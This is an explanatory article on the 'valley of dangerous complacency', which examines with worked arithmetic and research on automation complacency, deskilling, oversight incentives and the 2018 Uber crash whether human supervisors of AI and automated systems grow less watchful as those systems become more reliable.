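# The valley of dangerous complacency in AI reliability

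## What is the valley of dangerous complacency?

The valley of dangerous complacency is the range of reliability in which a machine works well enough that people stop guarding against its failures, but still fails often enough that they shouldn't stop. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, who used it on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. People stay alert around a machine below this range because it fails so often, and they can safely relax around one above it because it fails so rarely.

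Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* is a thought experiment of fewer than 300 words. Its one worked example uses round numbers and describes a robotic car whose driver can take back the wheel. The page gives no data and makes no explicit argument about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

### The three cars

Yudkowsky imagines a self-driving car at three levels of reliability. If it makes the correct decision 99% of the time, the driver has to grab the wheel daily, which keeps the driver alert and practiced at overriding the car. If it is right 100% of the time, the driver can safely relax. At 99.99%, the driver must step in on one day in 100 to avoid a crash. Watching the car feels unrewarding because almost nothing happens, and the car seems safe, so the driver becomes less alert and their driving skills decline. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the car crashes after a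 couple of months.

The figures are consistent if the car faces about 100 decisions a day in which an error would matter, an assumption the page leaves out. A real car's software makes far more small adjustments than that, so a "decision" here has to be something like a choice at a junction or a response to another car braking. A car that is right 99% of the time errs once in 100 decisions, so it needs about one intervention a day. At 99.99%, it errs once in 10,000 decisions, or about once every 100 days.

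An average of one failure in 100 days does not promise the driver 100 safe days. Suppose each day carries an independent 1% chance of a failure. The chance of at least one failure within *n* days is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which comes to 26% after 30 days and 45% after 60. It passes one half on day 69. Yudkowsky's "couple of months" is therefore about right as the point where a failure becomes more likely than not. It is also the point where a crash becomes more likely than not, but only on the assumption that the driver misses whatever failure comes first. A driver who still caught half of them would face a 0.5% chance of crashing each day, and the even-odds point would move out to about four and a half months.

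By the same arithmetic, the two imperfect cars would feel different to their drivers. The 99% car gets through a day without a mistake more than a third of the time, but it gets through a week without one less than once in a thousand weeks. The 99.99% car has a mistake-free week 93% of the time, so its driver can easily go a month or two without any reminder that the car makes mistakes.

The range of accuracy that falls in the valley depends on how many critical decisions the car makes, because that number affects how often the driver sees a failure. With 1,000 critical decisions a day, a car that is right 99.99% of the time would fail about every ten days, and its driver would get fairly regular practice. With ten a day, it would fail about once in three years.

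### Three claims in one example

The *failure rate* is how often the system would do something harmful if no one intervened, counted per decision or per day. The *supervisor* is the person whose job is to notice the system's failures and correct them in time, in this example the driver. The *miss rate* is the share of failures that the supervisor does not correct in time. The *accident rate* is the failure rate multiplied by the miss rate.

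Between the 99% car and the 99.99% car, the failure rate falls by a factor of 100. Everything else in Yudkowsky's story concerns the miss rate, and it contains three separate claims:

- Watchfulness falls as failures become rarer, so the driver notices too late that the car is going wrong.
- The skill of taking over decays, so a driver who does notice may still handle the emergency badly.
- The net result can be worse than with the less reliable car.

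Each of these could be true without the others. Someone who commutes in the robotic car but drives an old one at weekends might stop paying attention yet still steer well when startled into taking over. A paid safety driver might watch the road all day and be badly out of practice. The remedies differ too, since a loud alarm could rouse an inattentive driver but wouldn't help one who is out of practice. Even if attention and skill both decline, the driver may crash less often than before, as long as failures have become rare enough to compensate.

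That last possibility shows that the concept is loose. By Yudkowsky's definition, a system is in the valley if people let down their guard around it while it still requires full vigilance. The system need not be more dangerous than its less reliable predecessor. Yudkowsky raises the stronger idea only at the end of the page, where he suggests that a 99.99% reliable system could be worse than a 99% reliable one if users become complacent. Evidence that supervisors stop watching would fit the definition, but establishing the stronger idea would also require comparing accident rates.

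### The comparison with the uncanny valley

Yudkowsky introduces the stronger idea by comparing it to the uncanny valley, in which people's satisfaction with a machine falls and then recovers as the machine becomes more humanlike. In his account, a partly humanlike machine disappoints people because its resemblance leads them to hold it to a human standard.

The two curves have the same shape and a similar cause. In each, some quality of the machine improves steadily (its likeness to a human, or its reliability), while the outcome people care about falls for a stretch before it rises again. The outcome falls because people start too early to judge the machine as if it were human, or to rely on it as if it were fully reliable.

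The comparison with the uncanny valley has a limit that Yudkowsky does not discuss. A person facing an almost-human robot feels uneasy, but the driver of the 99.99% car finds the ride more pleasant as reliability rises, and only a count of accidents would reveal that safety had fallen. The page says that safety improves again with enough reliability, but does not estimate how much is enough.

### When Yudkowsky wrote the page, and where he put it

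The page was most likely written between 2015 and 2017, well before ChatGPT appeared. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, on the online forum LessWrong, dates the Arbital writing of Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others to those years. LessWrong later imported the articles.

Arbital filed the valley page under *AI safety mindset* (Yudkowsky, 2017), which advises AI designers to think about how a design could go wrong instead of picturing it going right. This habit comes from computer security, where experts presume that a new scheme is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack, and where even a long run of failed attacks gives only probabilistic evidence that the scheme is secure. The driver of the 99.99% car goes against this advice by treating a run of uneventful days as proof that the car is safe.

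According to the parent page, if NASA engineers found that a space probe's software would crash when seven planets lined up perfectly, they would fix the fault without waiting to see whether the planets ever did, because a crash under any conditions, however exotic, means the design is broken. The valley page recommends no remedy, but applying this reasoning to the car would mean repairing the 99.99% system instead of asking its driver to concentrate harder.

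The explicit link to powerful AI also comes from the parent page. Its list of child pages describes the valley in one line as the situation where "the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with the broad abilities of a human mind) works often enough that people let down their guard but still has bugs. The line again uses the example of a car, which here steers almost perfectly but occasionally heads off a cliff. It includes no argument for extending the example from cars to AGI, but it indicates that Yudkowsky had AGI in mind when he chose such an ordinary example.

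### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The worry is decades older than Arbital. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals with industrial process plants and includes some examples from aircraft flight decks. Bainbridge started from the irony that designers regard human operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, but leave them whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, these are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

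Taking over from a machine is hard, partly because physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process swing back and forth around the target. An operator who has spent years only monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge fades too, since people readily recall only what they use often. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a person who must take over suddenly has no time for this. Emergencies also call for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than average despite being out of practice.

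Citing laboratory work on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens, and that operators will not monitor an automatic system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm has failed. Making operators write a log does not solve the problem either, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

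Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make the machine fail more often to keep people alert, as Yudkowsky's cars might suggest, because the operator would stop trusting the system. The paper instead suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. It noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience through their normal work, as Yudkowsky's 99% driver does. Bainbridge wrote that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

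Bainbridge's 1983 paper therefore already contains two of the three claims in the car example, in more detail. Bainbridge argued that automation can enlarge the human operator's problems, but did not make the third claim, that a more reliable plant has more accidents than a less reliable one. The paper is short and conceptual, and it draws on other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own.

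Macroresilience's *People Make Poor Monitors for Computers* (2011) extends Bainbridge's argument to aviation and finance. It quotes the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, who held that errors become harder to detect and recover from as reliability approaches but does not reach 100%. The article's main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. When the computer lost its airspeed data, it disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode called alternate law, which removes many of the limits that normally make an Airbus almost impossible to stall. The aircraft stalled, and the co-pilot pulled back on the stick, the opposite of what recovery required. He had quite possibly never flown in alternate law. A US Airways instructor said that none of that airline's 17 aircraft of the same type had ever entered that mode.

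The crash is a better example of lost or missing practice than of inattention. It also doesn't settle automation's net effect on safety, because a single accident doesn't show how many accidents the same automation prevented. The article itself concedes that novices almost certainly get better results with the Airbus system, which sets hard limits on what a pilot can do, than with Boeing's, which lets pilots override the limits.

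Later writers have returned to Bainbridge's problem. Strauch's retrospective, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), concludes that it remains unsolved, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the point about lost practice to people who oversee AI. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes an economic version of the problem, based on research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. They argue that the pay needed to keep people checking an AI's output rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, because almost all checks find no errors.

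### Stein's valley of AI trust

The similar phrase "valley of AI trust" has a different meaning. Gregory Stein, a robotics and machine learning researcher, used it on the blog Caches to Caches in March 2020 to warn of a dip in overall safety caused by adopting automation prematurely. He had noticed that people were accepting AI much sooner than experts had predicted. He quoted one forecast that society would tolerate self-driving cars only if they cut the rate of fatal accidents from one in a million hours of driving to one in a billion. But drivers had adopted Tesla's Autopilot without waiting for any such improvement.

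Stein attributed this to commercial incentives, hype, and the difficulty of telling from outside which tasks an AI can handle. Image generators of the time, for example, drew convincing human faces but did badly with two sheep in a field with a boat behind them, and an ordinary consumer could not have predicted this. He also cited IBM's Watson, which hospitals welcomed but which later made dangerous recommendations. He advised people to be sceptical of new systems and to require new evidence that they are reliable each time they take on a wider range of tasks.

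Stein's valley occurs when people hand a task to a machine before it can do the task as well as the person it replaces. This can happen without a long run of good performance or any lapse in attention, and better information would do much to prevent it. By contrast, Yudkowsky's driver may know the car's exact failure rate and have judged the car correctly when buying it, yet still stop watching the road by the second month.

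## Do people watch less as a machine fails less?

People miss more failures when automation has been working steadily, at least if they have another task to do at the same time. Whether they miss even more as failures become rarer is less certain. Few experiments have compared different levels of reliability, and most used automation that failed several times an hour. Yudkowsky's 99.99% reliable car fails about once in 100 days.

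Researchers use two overlapping terms for the problem. *Automation complacency* means that people detect faults less well when automation is in charge than when they do the task by hand, as when a pilot fails to notice that the autopilot has drifted off course. *Automation bias* means that people use an automated recommendation instead of seeking out and weighing information themselves, as when a doctor accepts a computer's wrong diagnosis without examining the scan.

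### The 1993 flight-simulator experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulation over four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants simultaneously steered by hand, managed the fuel, and supervised an automatic system meant to detect engine malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunction the system missed.

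For some participants, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or about 56%. For the others, its reliability alternated between a low and a high level every ten minutes. Participants with alternating reliability caught 82% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, compared with 33% for those with constant reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the other experiment, where supervising the automation was the only task, participants caught nearly every failure regardless of the automation's reliability.

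The difference between the constant 88% and constant 56% groups was not statistically significant, although people often cite this work as evidence that more reliable automation makes its users less watchful. Participants did about as badly with automation that missed one malfunction in eight as with automation that missed more than four in ten. The groups were small, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The experiment clearly showed that steady performance, even if mediocre, leads people to stop checking when other work competes for their attention. That result alone would predict an inattentive driver in Yudkowsky's 99% car as well as in the 99.99% one.

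### Rarer failures

Later experiments did find that reliability affects monitoring. May, Molloy and Parasuraman reported in 1993 that people caught fewer failures as the automation became more reliable, and Bagheri and Jamieson found the same in 2004 with a similar set-up. Bailey's *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004) tested more realistic levels of reliability. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching a display for failures, and in the second of two studies they had to spot a single automation failure over three sessions. High reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which kept declining as they gained experience with the system. Trust rose with reliability, and people who trusted the automation more monitored it less well. This work, which Bailey and Mark Scerbo published in a journal in 2007, supports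 Yudkowsky's claim about watchfulness better than the more famous 1993 experiment does.

Frequent failures keep reminding participants that the automation can fail, so some researchers have used only one failure per person. Molloy and Parasuraman found in 1996 that people with several tasks were more likely to miss a lone failure late in a half-hour session than an early one. In a 1999 driving simulator study by de Waard and colleagues, about half the drivers did not take back control when their automated car failed to react to an emergency. These designs come closer to the 99.99% car, but each person contributes a single hit or miss, so the estimates are rough. Participants also spend only a session or two in a laboratory, rather than months commuting without a failure.

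### How attention moves away from the automation

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and attributed complacency to how people divide their attention. It appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one. Participants who neglect the steering see the aircraft drift within seconds, but they usually see nothing go wrong when they neglect the automated gauges, so their attention moves to the steering. Each period without a visible problem then builds trust and makes the next check seem less necessary. Even a missed failure can build trust if it has no visible consequence, because the person assumes the automation worked.

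Getting people to look at the automation does not fully solve the problem. In a 1997 experiment, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, and participants still missed failures. People can look at a display without taking in what it shows, much like Bainbridge's log-keeping operators. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, similar lapses of attention contribute to automation bias, which leads people to overlook problems because the computer did not flag them (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong advice (errors of commission). Both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices.

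The 1993 participants became complacent only when the experimenters gave them other work. Drivers of automated cars aren't assigned a second task, but they find their own. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared manual driving with partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as use a phone. Their mental workload was not significantly different. Because the analysis compares partial automation with manual driving, it cannot show whether drivers pay less attention to a better system than to a worse one. Measuring how often drivers look away or use a phone also doesn't show how many failures they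 would miss.

### People checking a coding agent

Programmers who delegate work to an AI agent have a similar supervisory task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect that made an automatic test fail. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the test but failed on a less obvious requirement or an unusual input. The instructions warned participants that the test covered only basic functionality.

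Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects. They nearly always went beyond the compulsory test, but often chose a check unlikely to expose the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example. In five cases they produced output that revealed the defect but did not recognise it. In 79% of the cases where they failed to resolve the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

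Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people check more carefully, and that a single success may be enough to make them less careful again. This would strongly support the valley if it held up, but they call the evidence suggestive because only six people had a correct task in between. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, though the difference remained significant after adjusting for this.

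The size of the drop is another reason for doubt. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before that round's visible failure. If the failure's effect had worn off, the success rate should have returned to about that level, not fallen to 9%. Chance probably explains part of the gap. Overall, participants resolved silent defects about as often after a visible failure (40%) as before one.

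### Is complacency the right explanation?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that complacency is a *folk model*, an everyday label that renames a behaviour without explaining it. If an investigator blames a missed warning on the pilot's complacency, and the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning, the explanation is circular and no observation could refute it. Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers define such concepts through measurable behaviour and use them to make predictions. The experiments support this reply, because complacency appeared only when people had competing tasks, and it could have appeared without them. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is stronger against accident reports, which rarely include an independent measure of how closely anyone was watching.

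Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a different objection in 2000. A person with several tasks should check a system that rarely fails only occasionally, and will miss some failures even if they divide their attention as well as possible. A count of missed failures is therefore not enough to demonstrate complacency, and researchers must show that people checked less often than they should have. A purely rational account has trouble explaining the 1993 results, because participants had far more reason to check the 56% automation than the 88% automation but did not clearly do better with it. The later studies fit that account better, since people monitored reliable automation less well.

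Neglect leads to the same miss rate whether or not it is rational, but the remedy differs. Urging people to concentrate will not help much if they have correctly judged that checking isn't worth the effort, as in Bastani and Cachon's pay argument. However, a driver has much more to lose from a missed failure than a volunteer in a simulator, so the same neglect is harder to defend on the road.

Researchers also disagree about the effect of how much a machine does, as distinct from how reliably it does it. The *lumberjack effect* is that the more of a task people hand to automation, the worse they perform when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier analysis of 18 experiments that supported the effect. More automation was associated with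 better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance after a failure and poorer understanding of what the system was doing. Few of those experiments used professional operators in realistic settings.

Jamieson and Skraaning used such a setting in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), where licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator. Crews with more automation handled failures no worse and were more aware of the situation. Wickens and colleagues objected that the failure was a stuck valve in the plant, while the automation that helped the crews kept working. Better automation might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. They added that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings currently were, and that there may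 have been too few crews to reveal an effect. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of touch with the process.

The objection about the valve is persuasive, because the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself fails. The simulator study therefore doesn't refute the effect, but the evidence for it still comes mainly from simpler laboratory tasks.

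### Do people lose the skill to take over?

A supervisor who notices a failure still needs the skill to deal with it. The most discussed recent evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced the AI, they used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

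The share of unaided examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients among the other possible explanations. The centres also became busier, with 795 examinations in the analysis from before the AI arrived and 1,382 from afterwards, with or without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled, since someone used to the AI's marks might search less carefully on days without them.

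Two other studies found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of AI use and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but showed no significant gain or loss without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial, describes a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not get worse, and those with high initial detection rates improved. That study covered only one centre, and its team included developers of the AI.

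A modest drop in detection would fit both the Polish and Norwegian results, so they conflict less than they seem to. The Polish study estimated a 31% reduction in the odds of finding an adenoma (confidence interval 11% to 47%). The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24% reduction in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% increase. In all three studies, the doctors still handled the instrument and searched for growths themselves. They kept far more practice than a driver whose car does the steering, so the findings cannot rule out the decline in driving skill that Yudkowsky describes.

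### What restores attention, and for how long?

Ordinary practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review. A short return to manual control has worked better. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants supervised an automated task for 40 minutes, and some then did the task by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they caught more of its failures than participants who had never taken over, and the benefit was still visible in the remaining 40 minutes or so. This supports Bainbridge's suggestion that operators take manual control for part of each shift.

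Feedback on a person's own mistakes may also help. After the first three tasks in the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants recognised more of the defects, although they did not check more often. Some of the gain may reflect growing familiarity with the tasks, and the experiment ended after the second round.

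Alternating reliability kept people alert in the 1993 study, but few operators would accept automation that periodically got worse. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes instead that cybersecurity teams let software handle some cases alone but require a person to regularly review a sample of them. Nobody has yet tested whether this keeps reviewers alert. If the software handled nearly all the sampled cases correctly, reviewing them might only increase the reviewer's trust in it.

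In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly authorise an agent's actions stop paying attention to what they approve. They recommend pausing deliberately at important steps, rotating supervisors, and giving them work that preserves their skills. Their paper is a position paper and does not test how well these measures work together. The manual-control and feedback experiments tracked benefits only until the experiments ended, but Yudkowsky's driver would need to stay alert for months.

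## Can a more reliable system cause more accidents?

A more reliable system can cause more accidents, but only if people's watchfulness falls faster than the machine's failures do. The accident rate *A* is the failure rate *f* multiplied by the miss rate *m*, which may itself depend on *f*:

A = f × m(f)

Suppose engineers improve a system so that its failure rate falls from f₁ to f₂. The accident rate rises only if

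m(f₂) / m(f₁) > f₁ / f₂

Accidents increase only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. If failures become half as common, the supervisor must miss more than twice as large a share of them. Evidence that people watch less is therefore not enough to show that accidents will increase. In the 1993 flight simulation, people missed similar shares of malfunctions with the two steady systems, so the more reliable one left fewer malfunctions uncaught.

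### The formula applied to Yudkowsky's cars

The 99% car fails about once a day and the 99.99% car about once in 100 days, so the better car has more accidents only if its driver is more than 100 times as likely to miss any given failure. If an alert driver in the 99% car misses one failure in 50, that driver has 0.02 accidents a day. A driver who sleeps through every trip in the 99.99% car has half as many, or 0.01 a day.

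No one can miss more than 100% of failures, so a large enough improvement in reliability always reduces accidents, but a smaller one may not. The table adds a car that is 99.9% reliable and whose driver misses half its failures.

| Car | Failures a day | Share the driver misses | Accidents a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 1 in 50 | 0.02 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1 in 2 | 0.05 |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | All | 0.01 |

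With these invented miss rates, the valley lies at 99.9%, and the 99.99% car is already out of it.

The result depends heavily on how good the alert driver is. An alert driver probably misses fewer than one failure in 50, because someone who crashed every 50 days would soon give up the car. If the alert driver misses only one in 500, the 99% car has 0.002 accidents a day. The 99.99% car is then more dangerous if its driver misses more than one failure in five, and it has five times as many accidents if its driver is asleep. Yudkowsky's stronger idea can therefore hold for his two cars, but only if the driver of the worse car is very good at catching its mistakes.

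### More trust, more use

People also use a system more when they trust it, so total harm can rise even if each use becomes safer. Hiroki Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes this point about institutions that review documents, such as patent offices. The number of undetected errors is the number of documents times the share that contain an error times the share of errors that reviewers miss.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 documents, 2% of them contain an error, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They catch 16 and miss 4. Later the error rate falls to 1%, but the office receives 3,000 documents and its hurried reviewers catch only 40% of the errors. Now they catch 12 and miss 18. As Naito notes, an institution observes only the errors that its reviewers detect, so this office would see its error count fall from 16 to 12 while the number of undetected errors rose from 4 to 18.

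The volume of work done with AI can jump sharply. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. But more use doesn't always increase overall harm. A person who lets an automated car drive them home instead of driving while exhausted adds to the expected number of accidents in automated cars, but may reduce the expected total across all cars.

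### The valley of degraded supervision

Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk, who work on the safety of self-driving cars, applied similar reasoning to road tests in 2019. A test car carries a safety driver who is supposed to catch its mistakes. Koopman and Osyk divided the car's progress into five regions:

- **Frequent dangerous failures.** The car tries to leave the road every few seconds, and the driver should end the test.
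- **Moderately frequent failures.** The driver expects trouble within seconds or minutes and stays attentive. The main risks are a badly executed response and, eventually, fatigue.
- **Infrequent failures.** The driver loses focus, but the car still fails often enough to be dangerous. Koopman and Osyk called this the "valley of degraded supervision".
- **Very infrequent failures, most of which the car detects itself.** With enough warning, even a fairly disengaged driver can take over.
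- **Practically no failures.** The driver is there in case the car is less reliable than its developers think.

They expected the driver to become steadily less dependable from the top of this list to the bottom. Accidents peak in the middle because the car has not yet improved enough to make up for the driver's decline. They concluded that a test programme needs failures of a kind and frequency that its drivers can handle, and that a lower failure rate is not necessarily better.

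Koopman and Osyk's argument is the closest match to Yudkowsky's stronger idea, but their curves are hypothetical. They drew one for drivers who supervise well and one for drivers who supervise badly. The test car became more dangerous than an ordinary human-driven car only on the curve for bad supervisors. Their argument makes the valley plausible, but it doesn't establish how deep the valley is or at what failure rate it begins.

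### Dell'Acqua's recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua built a mathematical model of the problem and tested it on people. In the model, a recruiter must decide whether a job candidate is good. A machine supplies a signal, and the recruiter can either rely on it or make an effort, at a cost *C*, that always reveals the right answer. The recruiter makes the effort only if the signal leaves enough doubt, meaning that the probability that the candidate is good lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

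The joint accuracy of the recruiter and the machine falls and then recovers as the machine improves. When the machine is useless, the recruiter is in doubt about every candidate, so they always make the effort and are always right. A perfect machine gives the right answer without any effort from the recruiter. Between these extremes, the recruiter sometimes trusts a confident signal that is wrong.

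Even in Dell'Acqua's model, a better machine can raise or lower joint accuracy, depending on the cost of effort, and the drop can be small. If half the candidates are good, a correct decision is worth 1, and the cost of effort is 0.1, the model's equations give a joint accuracy of 99.0% with a machine that would be right 75% of the time by itself, and 98.4% with one that would be right 87.5% of the time. The share of candidates who receive the recruiter's full effort falls from 80% to 41%. If the cost of effort is 0.3 instead, the better machine raises joint accuracy from 91.0% to 93.8%.

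The result depends heavily on the assumption that effort guarantees the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is unrealistic, and says that if effort sometimes failed, the curve would be J-shaped, with the team doing better with an excellent machine than with a useless one. The assumption also excludes cases where the machine is more accurate than a person who tries hard.

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the candidate's mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so each had a correct answer. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and the instructions told them roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the analysis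 used the other 32.

Recruiters without AI spent an average of 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 85% AI spent about as long, while those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer. The weaker AI thus seems to have made recruiters work harder, but there is little sign that the better one made them lazier than recruiters without AI.

The accuracy results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the published estimates that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75% AI and 74.4% with the 85% AI. The one-point difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI scored higher, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

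Collins objected that the better AI would have scored 85% if the recruiters had simply left it alone. On this view, their problem was too much intervention. The accident-rate formula leaves out this kind of error, because it assumes that supervisors never spoil a correct decision. If *k* is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn, the full error rate is

f × m + (1 − f) × k

The 85% AI was wrong in 15% of cases, but the recruiters using it were wrong in about 26%. Even if they missed all of its errors, they must have overturned at least one in eight of its correct recommendations. Recruiters with the perfect AI overrode it about 15% of the time, although they had been told it was almost always right.

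Collins also pointed out that the instructions described the two imperfect AIs in different words as well as different numbers. One had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". He suspected that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, but was more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. The experiment shows that a ten-point improvement in an AI can fail to improve its users' decisions, but it doesn't show convincingly that the improvement made those decisions worse.

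### What it costs to keep people checking

Bastani and Cachon's pay argument leads to a valley even if workers' attention never lapses. Suppose a thorough check costs a worker $1 worth of effort and always finds any error, and the employer can reward only correct results. Checking changes the result only when the AI is wrong, so the reward must be at least $1/*f* to make checking worthwhile, where *f* is the AI's error rate. That is $100 if the AI errs in 1% of cases and $10,000 if it errs in 0.01%. The employer must also pay this reward almost every time, because almost all results are correct.

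*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The cost also grows without limit under cleverer schemes, such as bonuses for a worker's overall score, though the minimum cost that Yin and colleagues derived for them grows much more slowly than 1/*f*.

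Now suppose that each undetected error costs the employer $1 million. At an error rate of 1%, a check prevents an expected loss of $10,000 for a reward of $100. At 0.01%, it prevents an expected loss of $100 for a reward of $10,000. The two amounts are equal at an error rate of one in 1,000. As the AI improves past that point, a rational employer stops paying for checks, and undetected errors jump from almost none to nearly one in 1,000 before falling again. The employer saves money throughout, but if the errors hurt other people, such as patients or pedestrians, those people are worse off.

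In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) found a similar jump in worker behavior. In their model, a slightly better AI can make a worker who is bad at checking stop doing the job by hand and pass on the AI's output unread. In their main example, the worker alone succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, so the switch makes results worse. This is closer to Stein's valley of AI trust than to Yudkowsky's valley, because the worker hands over the task too early.

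### The Tempe crash and evidence from the road

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency as a contributing factor.

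The circumstances fit the valley of degraded supervision. Marc Green's *Death By Uber 3* reports that Vasquez had completed the same route 72 times and that Uber had cut the number of safety drivers per car from two to one despite warnings from some employees. The system was far from perfect. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, most of them minor rear-end collisions.

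Even so, inattention may not fully explain the death. Green argues that many ordinary drivers watching the road would also have hit Herzberg in the dark, although Vasquez would have had a better chance of avoiding her if she had been looking. A single crash also cannot show whether an earlier, less reliable version of the car would have been safer. That would require knowing how many failures Uber's drivers caught and how many they missed.

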